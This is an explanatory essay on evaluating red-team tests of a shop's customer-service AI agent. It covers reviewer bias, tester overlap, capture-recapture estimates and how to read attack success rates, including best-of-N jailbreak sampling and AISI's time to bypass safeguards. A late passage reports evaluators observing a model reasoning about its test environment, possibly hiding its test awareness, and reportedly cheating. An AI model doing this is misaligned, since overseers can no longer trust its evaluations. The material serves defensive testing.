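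Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.017 to 0.206 because the claim lowered its detection rate by 22 points but its false alarm rate by 41. A reviewer that reports nearly everything can't score much above zero, however capable it is, because both of its rates are close to 1. The claim made Sonnet more selective, so its score could better reflect its ability. This isn't a reason to tell Claude that its code is sound. Asking it to report only flaws that it can demonstrate might have the same effect without a false statement, although Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test this.

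The reasons the models gave fit this explanation. Two of the researchers checked whether each report on a flawed file named the file's known flaw. Sonnet's reports did so in 42.4 percent of cases after the neutral request and 58.5 percent after the claim. Multiplying these figures by Sonnet's detection rates shows that it identified the known flaw in about 41 percent of the flawed files after the neutral request and about 44 percent after the claim. For Opus 4.5 the figures are about 52 and 55 percent. So on balance, the reports these two models lost after the claim were about something other than the known flaw. GPT-4o-mini, however, identified the known flaw in only 8 of the 247 files after the claim.

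The false-alarm rates in the table are upper limits, because a repaired file may contain other real flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 reports on repaired files and judged that a quarter described genuine flaws, which developers had later fixed. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5 percent. Opus reported flaws in about 220 of the 250 repaired files, so perhaps 126 files did contain real flaws. It would then have raised about 94 false alarms on the other 124 files, a rate of 76 percent instead of 88. All the sampled reports were produced under the neutral wording, so the right-hand column can't be corrected in the same way.

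### Earlier verdicts, reputation and framing

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cues on eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the code the same and changed only a sentence or two of the request. They tried two versions of each cue, and the table shows one of them.

| Cue | Reassuring wording | Alarming wording | Average susceptibility |
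|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Recognising safe code avoids needless delays | Missing a flaw could lead to a security breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 23.5% |
| Author's reputation | A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | 18.4% |

These percentages are relative changes, not percentage points. Susceptibility here is the gap in detection between the two wordings, divided by detection after a neutral request. For example, if a model finds 80 percent of flaws after a neutral request, 70 percent after a reassuring verdict and 88.8 percent after an alarming one, the gap is 18.8 points and the susceptibility is 18.8/80, or 23.5 percent.

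Shahriar and colleagues measured detection and false-alarm rates on 435 flawed functions in C and C++ and 435 repaired ones. Across 48 combinations of model and wording, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms. They compare the cues to a volume knob because the cues change how much a model reports without making its reports more accurate.

One objection is that an earlier verdict is information, and a sensible reviewer should use it. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a model which used a warning to look harder would not also have reported more sound functions as flawed. This shows that the models didn't look more effectively, but a reviewer who accepts weaker evidence of a flaw after a credible warning isn't necessarily being irrational. The researchers gave the same verdicts to flawed and sound code, so the verdicts in the experiment were uninformative,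 whereas last year's report on the address tool is somewhat informative. But the shop is paying for a second opinion. If the new reviewer's answers move towards last year's verdict, the shop gets part of the old opinion back and may mistake it for confirmation.

The shop also can't just correct for the effect, because the models didn't all move in the same direction. GPT 5.2 found about 9 percentage points fewer flaws in C and C++ after reading that an analysis had marked the code vulnerable than after the neutral request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost the same number of flaws whether a security engineer or a junior developer was named as the author, but some of the flaws differed. It caught 12 only when the junior developer was named and 15 others only when the engineer was.

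Earlier verdicts also mattered more for flaws that take several steps of reasoning to find, such as using memory after it has been freed. Detection of these flaws changed by about 17 points on average, compared with 10 for flaws that have a recognisable pattern. A fraud that unfolds over twenty messages probably also takes several steps of reasoning to find.

The second version of the framing cue asked models either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them. Compared with the neutral request, asking for violations raised detection by 16 points, and asking for verification lowered it by 4. False alarms moved in the same direction as detection. The shop should therefore ask an AI reviewer to find chats in which the agent gave away an address, rather than to confirm that addresses are safe, only if somebody has time to sort the extra reports.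 The experiment limited each explanation to ten words, which may have left the models less room to reason than usual.

### Assurances and alarms about one detail

An earlier report may contain claims that are too vague to check, such as "this code is safe", but also specific ones, such as "line 12 makes sure that this number is not negative". In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI reviewers treat false claims of the specific kind. They wrote a program that analyses a C or C++ function and writes notes on which operations have a safety check and which don't. They then altered the notes so that some flawed functions came with false assurances that the missing check was there, and some repaired functions came with false alarms that an existing check was missing. Every model also judged the same functions with true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes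 differed.

True notes hardly helped, raising accuracy by about 2 points in the two set-ups where the researchers measured this. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. One DeepSeek model found 75 percent of the flawed functions with true notes and 64 percent with false assurances. Four of the seven models that the researchers tested later lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. The DeepSeek model cleared more of the repaired functions after a false alarm (79 percent) than after true notes (67 percent).

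The model's written answers suggest why. It disputed the note in 80 percent of its answers to false alarms, but in only 28 percent of its answers to false assurances. A false alarm points to a supposedly missing check, so the model went to the line, found the check and rejected the note. When told that the check was there, the model often repeated this as fact and moved on. Yet when Liu and Gao asked the same model only to check each claim, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. So it could usually spot a false assurance, but often didn't check the claim while reviewing.

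In the seven later models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. If claims changed only willingness to report, the two effects should have been equally strong. This result is compatible with that of Shahriar and colleagues, whose models read general verdicts with no line to look up. When a claim is specific, its effect also depends on whether the reviewer checks it.

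The size of the effect is uncertain. One of the seven later models, which labelled most functions vulnerable regardless, showed no such imbalance. A model from Alibaba seemed unaffected on the first set of functions but lost 11 points on another. The false assurances were also easy to refute by reading a function of at most 150 lines, while a wrong statement about a whole system may be harder to catch.

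For the shop, the riskiest sentence to pass on to reviewers is something like "the agent always checks that the order belongs to the customer". It is specific and reassuring, so an AI reviewer may well accept it without checking it.

### Withholding, delaying or checking the claims

Liu and Gao also compared ways of protecting a reviewer from false assurances. The figures below are for the DeepSeek model. The middle column gives the change in the share of flawed functions the model found despite the assurances.

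| Remedy | Change in detection | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the assurances and keep the alarms | No effect | Lost 10 points when the notes were true |
| Present assurances as claims that the model should verify | 18 points, then 8 on new functions | The 8 points were not statistically significant |
| Review first without the notes, then reconsider with them | 5 points | Exploratory result |
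| Check each claim in a separate step and remove the refuted ones | 6 points | Exploratory result |
| Check each claim in a separate step and show which ones the code contradicts | 12 points | Doubles the number of requests to the model |

Withholding earlier findings works better for general verdicts than for details. A model that never reads "this code is safe" behaves as it does after a neutral request. Dishonest contributors can exploit reassuring descriptions, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that removing the descriptions before the review generally restored detection. But removing a specific note may deprive reviewers of true, useful information about where in the code to look.

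The second row is a reason to be cautious about advice on wording. The remedy at first gained 16 functions and lost one, but Liu and Gao had picked it as the best of four on the same set of functions. Most of the gain disappeared when they tried it on others. They then developed further remedies on separate data, chose one and tested it once on 300 new pairs of functions.

That remedy, checking separately and showing the contradictions, raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent, with no loss when the notes were true. The Alibaba model's detection rose from 78 to 84 percent, but this gain was not statistically significant.

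The shop shouldn't expect the same 12-point gain from separate checking on flaws that no earlier claim mentions. On those functions, false assurances had lowered the DeepSeek model's detection by only about 6 points, so separate checking raised detection by more than the assurances had lowered it. This is probably because each false assurance was about the check that was missing, so telling the model that the code contradicts the assurance nearly tells it where the flaw is.

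A first pass without the notes recovered less, but it was the only remedy that made true notes measurably useful, adding 5 points of accuracy. Liu and Gao also cite some support from people, an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants relied less on an AI system's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Nobody has tested this on people who review customer chats. A first pass without notes is still a sensible default, because it takes little extra time and leaves a dated record of what the reviewers found unaided.

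### What the shop should hand over, and when

The shop should separate facts that define a flaw from claims about whether the agent has one. From the start, reviewers need the facts, such as the rule that a clerk refunds only lost or returned parcels. Most claims can wait until they have read all 200 chats and filed their notes.

| What the shop has on file | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| "In March a tester got a refund with a forged receipt." | Show it in full after the first reading |
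| The clerk's comments beside the chats | Hide them during the first reading, then show them |
| "The address tool passed last year's test." | Ask reviewers to find chats in which the agent revealed or changed an address wrongly, and say afterwards what last year's test covered |
| "The agent always checks whose order it is." | Have someone check it separately against the logs |
| "Our most experienced engineer built the refund tool." | Leave it out |

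The March receipt is the hardest case. If the reviewers have time for only one reading, the shop should probably show it at the start. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, reminding reviewers of a rarely checked bug raised detection of a similar one by 50 points. Detection of other bugs fell by less, and that drop may have been due to chance. If there is time for a second reading, the shop can show the receipt after the first and get the benefits of reading both with and without the reminder.

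An AI reviewer needs stricter separation, because anything in its instructions can affect every answer. The shop can run the first pass in a session that contains only the chats and the definition of a flaw. A second session can check the old claims one at a time, quoting the message or log entry that supports or contradicts each. A third session can then review the chats again using the results, including the refuted claims.

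For the claim about checking orders, a separate check means taking 30 refunds at random and looking in the agent's log for the step where it matched each order to the customer's account. One refund without that step proves the claim false. If the agent skips the step in a tenth of all refunds, a sample of 30 will miss the problem about 4 percent of the time. If it skips the step in only one refund in a hundred, the sample will miss it about 74 percent of the time, so the shop would do better to have a program search the whole log.

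## Dividing testers among briefs and estimating what they missed

The furniture shop can give its four outside testers different briefs. A second tester who finds much the same flaws as the first adds little, so the shop should divide the briefs to keep overlap low. It can use any overlap that remains to roughly estimate how many flaws none of the four testers found.

For a single flaw, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the first tester has a chance *p*₁ of finding it, the second has a chance *p*₂, and so on up to the last of *k* testers, who all work separately. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

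1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

Each bracketed term is the chance that one tester misses the flaw, so multiplying them gives the chance that all of them miss it. If each of four testers has a 25 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all four miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, and the chance that at least one finds it is about 68 percent.

The formula overestimates how many flaws testers will find when people put an average detection rate into it. Suppose half of the agent's flaws are obvious, and each tester finds 90 percent of them, while the other half are subtle, and each tester finds 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the formula predicts that four testers will find 94 percent of all flaws. They will actually find nearly all the obvious flaws but only 34 percent of the subtle ones, which makes 67 percent overall.

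### Separate work, shared mistakes

Engineers once made a similar error about safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, they should almost never fail together. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

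Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

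Programmers at both universities had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true on a computer that keeps a limited number of digits. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the flaws involved two or more programs. The researchers had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and they didn't think it caused these mistakes. They suggest, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When asked which parts those were, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

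The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little work experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others had made. Despite these shared mistakes, groups of three programs from this experiment, voting by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were worse than some single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, 2001). The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with many of them (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

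### When flaws differ in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained mathematically why programs written separately should fail on the same inputs. The same reasoning applies to flaws that testers miss.

Let *m* be the chance that a tester misses a particular flaw. Two similar testers who work separately both miss it with probability *m*². To find the share of all flaws that both miss, take the average over every flaw:

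average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance measures how much *m* differs from flaw to flaw, and it can't be negative. Together, two similar testers therefore miss more flaws than the product of their average miss rates suggests, unless every flaw is equally hard to find. If the first tester misses a flaw, that is a reason to think the flaw is hard to find and the second tester will probably miss it too.

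Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 percent of the time. Two programs chosen separately fail together 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If testers using method A miss a flaw with probability *a*, and testers using method B miss it with probability *b*, then for one tester of each kind:

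average of *a* × *b* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, a mixed pair misses even fewer flaws than independence would predict.

### Checkers and testers on a railway program

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied both models to an experiment in which computer science students looked for flaws in two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted flaws of kinds the researchers had seen at real signalling contractors. Some students learned to check the code by reading it, and others learned to test what the program did. The data come from 27 checkers and 36 testers.

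On average, a checker missed 42.6 percent of the flaws and a tester missed 48.3 percent. The researchers used the miss rates for each flaw to calculate what pairs would miss, rather than having students work in pairs.

| Pair | Missed, if the average rates are simply multiplied | Missed, allowing for differences between flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
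| One checker and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Checkers were better individually, but replacing one of two checkers with a tester reduced the share of missed flaws from 24.4 to 18.9 percent because the two methods tended to miss different flaws. For instance, 94 percent of testers but only 15 percent of checkers missed one flaw, while 81 percent of checkers and 28 percent of testers missed another. The mixed pair did best on both programs, though its advantage was smaller on the one where the covariance was slightly positive.

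Littlewood and colleagues show that when several methods are equally good, it is best to spread effort among them as evenly as possible. With five people and three methods, a split of 2, 2 and 1 beats a split of 3, 1 and 1. Being equally good is a demanding condition, because the methods must also be equally good when the team repeats them.

A single tester also finds fewer new flaws the longer she works on one system. The flaws she hasn't found after a week are mostly the ones that are hard for her, so at some point the shop should replace her rather than extend her contract. Bug bounties like those for Chrome and Firefox, where the typical recipient had collected only one reward, continually bring in new people. By the same reasoning, running one AI attacker many times with one brief should yield fewer new flaws with each run, but none of these studies measured how quickly the yield falls.

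The experiments on instructions suggest that a brief, like a method, influences which flaws are easy to find. But nobody has measured the miss rate for each flaw under two briefs on the same system, so the shop has to guess the covariance between the two briefs' miss rates.

### How little evaluators overlap

Usability evaluators look for features of a product that confuse or delay its users. To measure how much their findings overlap, researchers take each pair of evaluators, divide the number of problems both report by the number that at least one reports, and average the results across pairs.

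*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies in which evaluators examined the same system with the same method. Average agreement ranged from 5 to 65 percent. Disagreement occurred among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and over severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. The review attributes this to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem, all of which a brief could make clearer. It concludes that nothing can remove the disagreement entirely, and that the simplest way to cope with it is to use several evaluators.

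Usability evaluators disagree even when they watch the same users. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse recordings of the same four sessions. The evaluators reported 93 problems between them. All four reported 20 percent of these, and 46 percent were each reported by only one evaluator. Rolf Molich gave 35 professionals the same five recordings of people using a car rental website. They found more than 200 problems, but only a few were reported by more than half of the professionals.

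Overlap can be even lower when teams plan their own tests. An article by the usability firm UIE describes an earlier study in the same series, in which nine teams evaluated one product. No problem appeared in all nine reports, and eight of the teams each missed at least 75 percent of the problems found overall.

The research firm MeasuringU has compared many such studies. Its article *Is What You See What You Get?* reports average agreement of 59 percent when researchers control the conditions and 17 percent when they control little, but its *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* gives about 27 percent for similarly loose conditions. All these figures are best treated as rough, partly because only one of the studies explained how the researchers decided that two reports described the same problem. Someone who counts "the refund page is unclear" and "customers can't tell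 whether they've been paid" as one problem will find more agreement than someone who counts them as two.

What confuses users is also partly a matter of opinion, so some problems that only one evaluator reported may not be real. The shop can more easily check whether a refund trick works, so its testers should agree more about what counts as a flaw, though they may still find different flaws.

### Four testers, two briefs

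Suppose the shop's agent has 20 flaws. Ten are of kinds the shop has listed, such as forged documents and double refunds, and ten are not. A tester with a targeted brief has a 0.6 chance of finding each flaw of a listed kind and a 0.05 chance of finding each of the others. A tester with an open brief has a 0.25 chance of finding each flaw, whether or not its kind is listed. The detection formula gives the average number of flaws each possible team would find.

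| Team | Listed flaws | Other flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four targeted | 9.7 | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Three targeted, one open | 9.5 | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| Two targeted, two open | 9.1 | 4.9 | 14.0 |
| One targeted, three open | 8.3 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Four open | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.7 |

(Rounding explains why the last row doesn't quite add up.)

On average, a single targeted tester finds 6.5 flaws and a single open tester finds 5. If the shop compared the briefs by trying each on one person, it would choose the targeted brief, give it to everyone and end up with the worst team in the table. A fourth targeted tester adds only 0.8 flaws, because the other three have already found nearly everything on the list, whereas an open tester in fourth place would add 2.3.

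The rule about spreading effort evenly doesn't apply here because the two briefs aren't equally effective when several testers are given the same one. Four open testers find about two more flaws than four targeted ones, so the best team isn't an even split.

The difference between 14.0 and 14.3 means little, because luck alone would move a single test's result by about two flaws in either direction and the detection chances are guesses. The guess for the open testers' chance of finding an unlisted flaw is particularly generous. If they tend to try familiar attacks, their chance might be only 0.1. Four open testers would then find 10.3 flaws on average, making them the worst team, while every mixed team would find between 11.4 and 11.8. A mixed team is a sensible choice when the shop doesn't know which guess is right.

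### When some flaws matter more

Counting flaws gives a £5 overpayment the same weight as a leaked address. Littlewood and colleagues describe a study of IBM software in which a third of the flaws found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A brief that leads testers to many such flaws does little to make a system safer.

Suppose each listed flaw does *w* times as much harm as each unlisted one, and the shop wants its testers to find the flaws that do the most harm in total. With the original detection chances, the best team depends on *w*.

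| Harm of a listed flaw, relative to another flaw (*w*) | Best team |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.6 | Four open |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | One targeted, three open |
| 1.4 to 3.2 | Two targeted, two open |
| 3.2 to 7.7 | Three targeted, one open |
| More than 7.7 | Four targeted |

The same table works if the flaws are equally harmful but unequal in number. If 15 of the 20 flaws were on the list, the ratio of listed to unlisted flaws would be three, and two testers of each kind would be best. If only 5 were on the list, the ratio would be a third, and it would be best to give all four testers the open brief.

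A shop that has just launched its agent knows little about how the agent fails, so its list probably covers a small share of the flaws, and it should lean towards open briefs. After several tests and a year of complaints, the list may cover most of what goes wrong, but by then the shop should also have repaired many of the listed flaws. A longer list therefore doesn't necessarily justify more targeted testing.

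Giving everyone a targeted brief makes sense mainly when the listed flaws are far more harmful than anything else the testers could plausibly find. For example, a bank with one week to check whether strangers can empty accounts might reasonably decide it doesn't need anyone to report rude answers.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the lake's population. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two testers:

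estimated total = (flaws the first tester found × flaws the second tester found) ÷ flaws both found

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It assumes that a flaw the first tester found is neither more nor less likely than any other to turn up in the second tester's report. Applied to the average counts for pairs of the shop's testers, it gives:

| Pair | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Actually found between them |
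|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two open | 5 and 5 | 1.25 | 20 | 8.8 |
| One targeted, one open | 6.5 and 5 | 1.6 | 20 | 9.9 |
| Two targeted | 6.5 and 6.5 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 9.4 |

The two targeted testers found 47 percent of the agent's flaws, but the formula puts the share at 80 percent, or 9.4 of an estimated 11.7. Both were looking for the same things, so their findings overlap heavily, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many flaws remain. The shop could easily make the same mistake without a formula, by taking comfort when its testers agree. Measured as in the usability studies, agreement is 39 percent between the two targeted testers and 14 percent between the two open ones.

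An open brief doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. The open pair's estimate is right only because the example makes every flaw equally easy for them to find. If each tester had a 0.4 chance of finding each of ten obvious flaws and a 0.1 chance of finding each of ten subtle ones, each would still find five on average, but the estimate would fall from 20 to 14.7. Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, so estimates from two similar testers will usually be too low.

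Giving testers opposite targets causes the reverse error. Suppose the shop could write a second list covering the other ten flaws, and gave each of two testers a different list. They would find 12.4 flaws between them, more than any pair in the table. But they would rarely find the same flaw, so the estimate would be about 70. The division of work that finds the most flaws can therefore be a poor basis for estimating how many remain.

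### Estimates on flaws that researchers planted

The railway experiment allows a check on real people, because the researchers had planted 16 flaws and so knew the right answer. Applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the miss rates that Littlewood and colleagues published gives these averages:

| Pair | Estimated total (true total: 16) | Share that would appear found | Share actually found |
|---|---|---|---|
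| Two checkers | 13.4 | 90% | 76% |
| Two testers | 12.6 | 88% | 69% |
| One checker and one tester | 17.0 | 76% | 81% |

The errors go in the directions the models predict. Estimates from two people using the same method were about a sixth to a fifth too low, while the mixed pair's estimate was slightly too high because the flaws that were hard for checkers tended to be easier for testers. The errors for same-method pairs are much smaller than in the shop's example, since neither method missed half of the flaws as completely as a targeted tester misses unlisted ones. Results from student reviewers and only sixteen flaws are weak evidence that the estimation method works elsewhere.

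These are also averages over many possible pairs, and the estimate from one real pair could be much further from the true number. Two of the shop's open testers have a 28 percent chance of finding no flaw in common, and then the formula divides by zero. If each finds five flaws, the estimate is 25 when they share one and 12.5 when they share two. So deciding that a forged receipt and a forged invoice are the same flaw may halve the estimate. The shop should write its rule for matching reports before anyone compares them.

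False reports also distort the estimate. Testers rarely invent the same nonexistent flaw, so false reports increase each person's count without increasing the overlap. If the two targeted testers had each also reported two things that weren't flaws, the estimate would rise from 11.7 to 19.9. That figure would be almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancel out. The shop should confirm every finding before using the formula.

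The testers must also work separately, on the same version of the agent, until they have handed in the findings that the shop will compare. If they share a chat channel, the overlap in their findings will reflect how much they talk. If the shop repairs a flaw after the first tester reports it, the second tester can't find it, and the estimate will be too high. The shop could keep the four testers apart for the first six of the ten days, collect and date their reports, and then let them work together for the rest.

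With two targeted and two open testers, the shop could calculate one estimate from the open pair, one from the targeted pair and four from the mixed pairs. A much lower estimate from the targeted pair than from the others would suggest that the agent has flaws outside the list. With so few flaws, none of the estimates will be precise. The shop should treat any estimate from two testers with the same brief as a minimum.

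### Planting known flaws

The shop can also estimate the total by planting flaws in the test copy and counting how many the testers find. If they find eight of ten planted flaws, their detection rate appears to be 80 percent. If they also find 12 real flaws, the total number of real flaws would be about 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15.

This method doesn't require two testers to find the same flaw, but the planted flaws must be as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the shop plants ten flaws taken from its own list and hires two targeted testers. On average they find 8.4 of the planted flaws and 9.4 of the 20 real ones, which gives an estimate of 11.2 real flaws. That is about as wrong as the estimate from overlap, and for the same reason. The testers' success with listed flaws doesn't show how likely they are to find the others.

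If the shop instead planted five listed flaws and five of other kinds, the testers would find 47 percent of the planted flaws, and the estimate would be 20. But the shop would have to plant kinds of flaws it hadn't thought to list. It could ask an outsider to choose them, or copy incidents at other companies. Taking flaws from real workplaces, as the railway researchers did, makes them more realistic, but those are still flaws that somebody managed to find.

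Ten planted flaws also give a very imprecise detection rate. Finding eight of ten is compatible with a true rate between 44 and 97 percent, so if testers found 12 real flaws, the total could be anywhere from 12 to 27. Planting more flaws would narrow the range but leave testers less time to find real ones.

An AI agent also makes it harder to plant a flaw without side effects. In ordinary software, a programmer can often do this by changing one line, and the shop could similarly switch off the order check in the refund tool. But adding a sentence to the agent's instructions may change how the agent behaves in other conversations, creating flaws that customers would never meet or hiding ones that they would. The shop should therefore plant flaws in the tools where it can, and rerun the testers' successful attacks on a copy without the planted flaws.

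Someone outside the product team should keep the list of planted flaws sealed until the testers report, then check that none of those flaws reaches the live shop. The shop should also pay the £500 reward for planted flaws, since testers can't tell them from real ones.

Planted flaws are more useful for showing that a test is poor than for showing that it is good. If the testers miss eight out of ten flaws that the organization considers easy, it has good reason to extend the test or change the brief before it looks at anything else. If they find all ten, it has learned only that they can find flaws like those.

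## Judging the report of a finished test

A red-team report usually opens with a few headline numbers, which are easy to misread. Suppose the furniture shop's four testers finish their ten days and send this summary:

> We made 1,000 attempts to get a false refund, and 20 succeeded, an attack success rate of 2 percent. We made 300 attempts to get another customer's address, and none succeeded. We found twelve distinct flaws, all involving forged documents or repeated refunds. The shop has since repaired all twelve.

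The summary doesn't show that refunds are 98 percent safe, that addresses are secure, or that the agent is ready to launch, though a manager might draw these conclusions from it.

### What a success rate counts

If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The testers could truthfully report either figure for the same agent, depending on whether they measure how often a single attempt works or how often at least one in 100 does. The higher figure is closer to what the shop should worry about, unless it blocks customers after a few failed attempts.

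Researchers sometimes compare success rates from one try with success rates from many tries as if they were the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers who ran the study reported that their own method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and a rival method on 31 percent. But they had sampled 392 answers to each request with their own method and kept the most promising one, while they sampled only one answer with the rival method. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once.

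Repeating a plain request many times can appear to work as well as a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, changing only a setting to make the answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, which used a different judge, the best method scored 88 percent and a single plain try scored 31 percent.

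The 87 percent figure also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to work. Suppose the testers had 100 goals and an average success rate of 2 percent. If every attempt had a 2 percent chance of working, 100 attempts at each goal would achieve about 87 of the goals. If attempts at two goals always worked and attempts at the rest never did, the same effort would achieve only two. The shop should therefore ask for the results for each goal.

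Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, which generally means the same goals, number of attempts and rule for counting a success. Comparing a best-of-392 rate to a single-try rate is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug to three-year survival on an old one. The other condition, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those quantities accurately. Here the usual difficulty is the judge, whose mistakes distort the reported rate:

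expected reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (judge's false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In one example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge labels 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. But the reported rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system.

False alarms distort the reported success rate more when real successes are rare. If the judge catches 90 percent of real successes and wrongly counts 5 percent of failures as successes, a true success rate of 2 percent would be reported as 6.7 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes. A reader should ask how often the judge's verdicts matched a careful person's on the system being tested, and should look at some of the reported successes.

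The goals need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of supposedly harmful requests that included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

### What finding nothing means

The 300 failed attempts to get an address are evidence that such attempts rarely work. If they worked 1 percent of the time, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and any higher rate would make that even less likely. The shop can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

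| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

This calculation treats the attempts as independent. If the testers tried ten tricks in thirty wordings each, and all wordings of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only ten independent ones. The result is then compatible with up to 26 percent of such tricks working.

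The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made, and an attacker can try other kinds. If all 300 attempts were in English, the bound does not cover requests in Polish. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says his team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Testers with a four-hour limit and a brief that covered only biology might have found nothing.

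AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the expert effort required differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. A report of no findings therefore probably reflects a short or narrow test rather than a flawless system. The report is more informative if it includes how much effort the testers spent. If specialists who broke the previous version in five hours failed to break the new one in two hundred, that would be good evidence of improvement.

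AI models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. That could mean GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at recognising tests, but a model may also recognise one without mentioning it.

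### Signs that the brief steered the result

All twelve of the shop's findings involve forged documents or repeated refunds. The flaws may be concentrated in those areas, or the testers may have looked mainly there because of the brief. A reader can look for four signs that the brief steered the testers, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
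|---|---|---|
| Every finding belongs to a category listed in the brief | The list was good, or there were few findings | The hours testers spent on each category and on anything else |
| Testers report mostly the same flaws | The system has few flaws, or a few very obvious ones | Each tester's brief and separate, dated list of findings |
| Free exploration found nothing, or the schedule had none | The testers had already searched widely, or the test was only a repair check | Notes on what they tried and when |
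| The report leaves out the brief | The brief contains working attacks or trade secrets | A confidential reading, or a detailed summary |

The first sign is weak evidence in a report with few findings. Suppose a quarter of the findings from a broad search would fall outside the list. All the findings would then fall inside it about 3 percent of the time if there were twelve (0.75¹²), but 24 percent of the time if there were five. The record of hours is stronger evidence. If the testers spent 290 of their 300 hours on listed categories, the shop knows very little about the others.

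Overlap between testers' findings is more informative when the testers had different briefs, because a shared targeted brief usually makes overlap-based estimates of the number of flaws too low. The case that few flaws remain is stronger if a tester with an open brief also finds little that is new.

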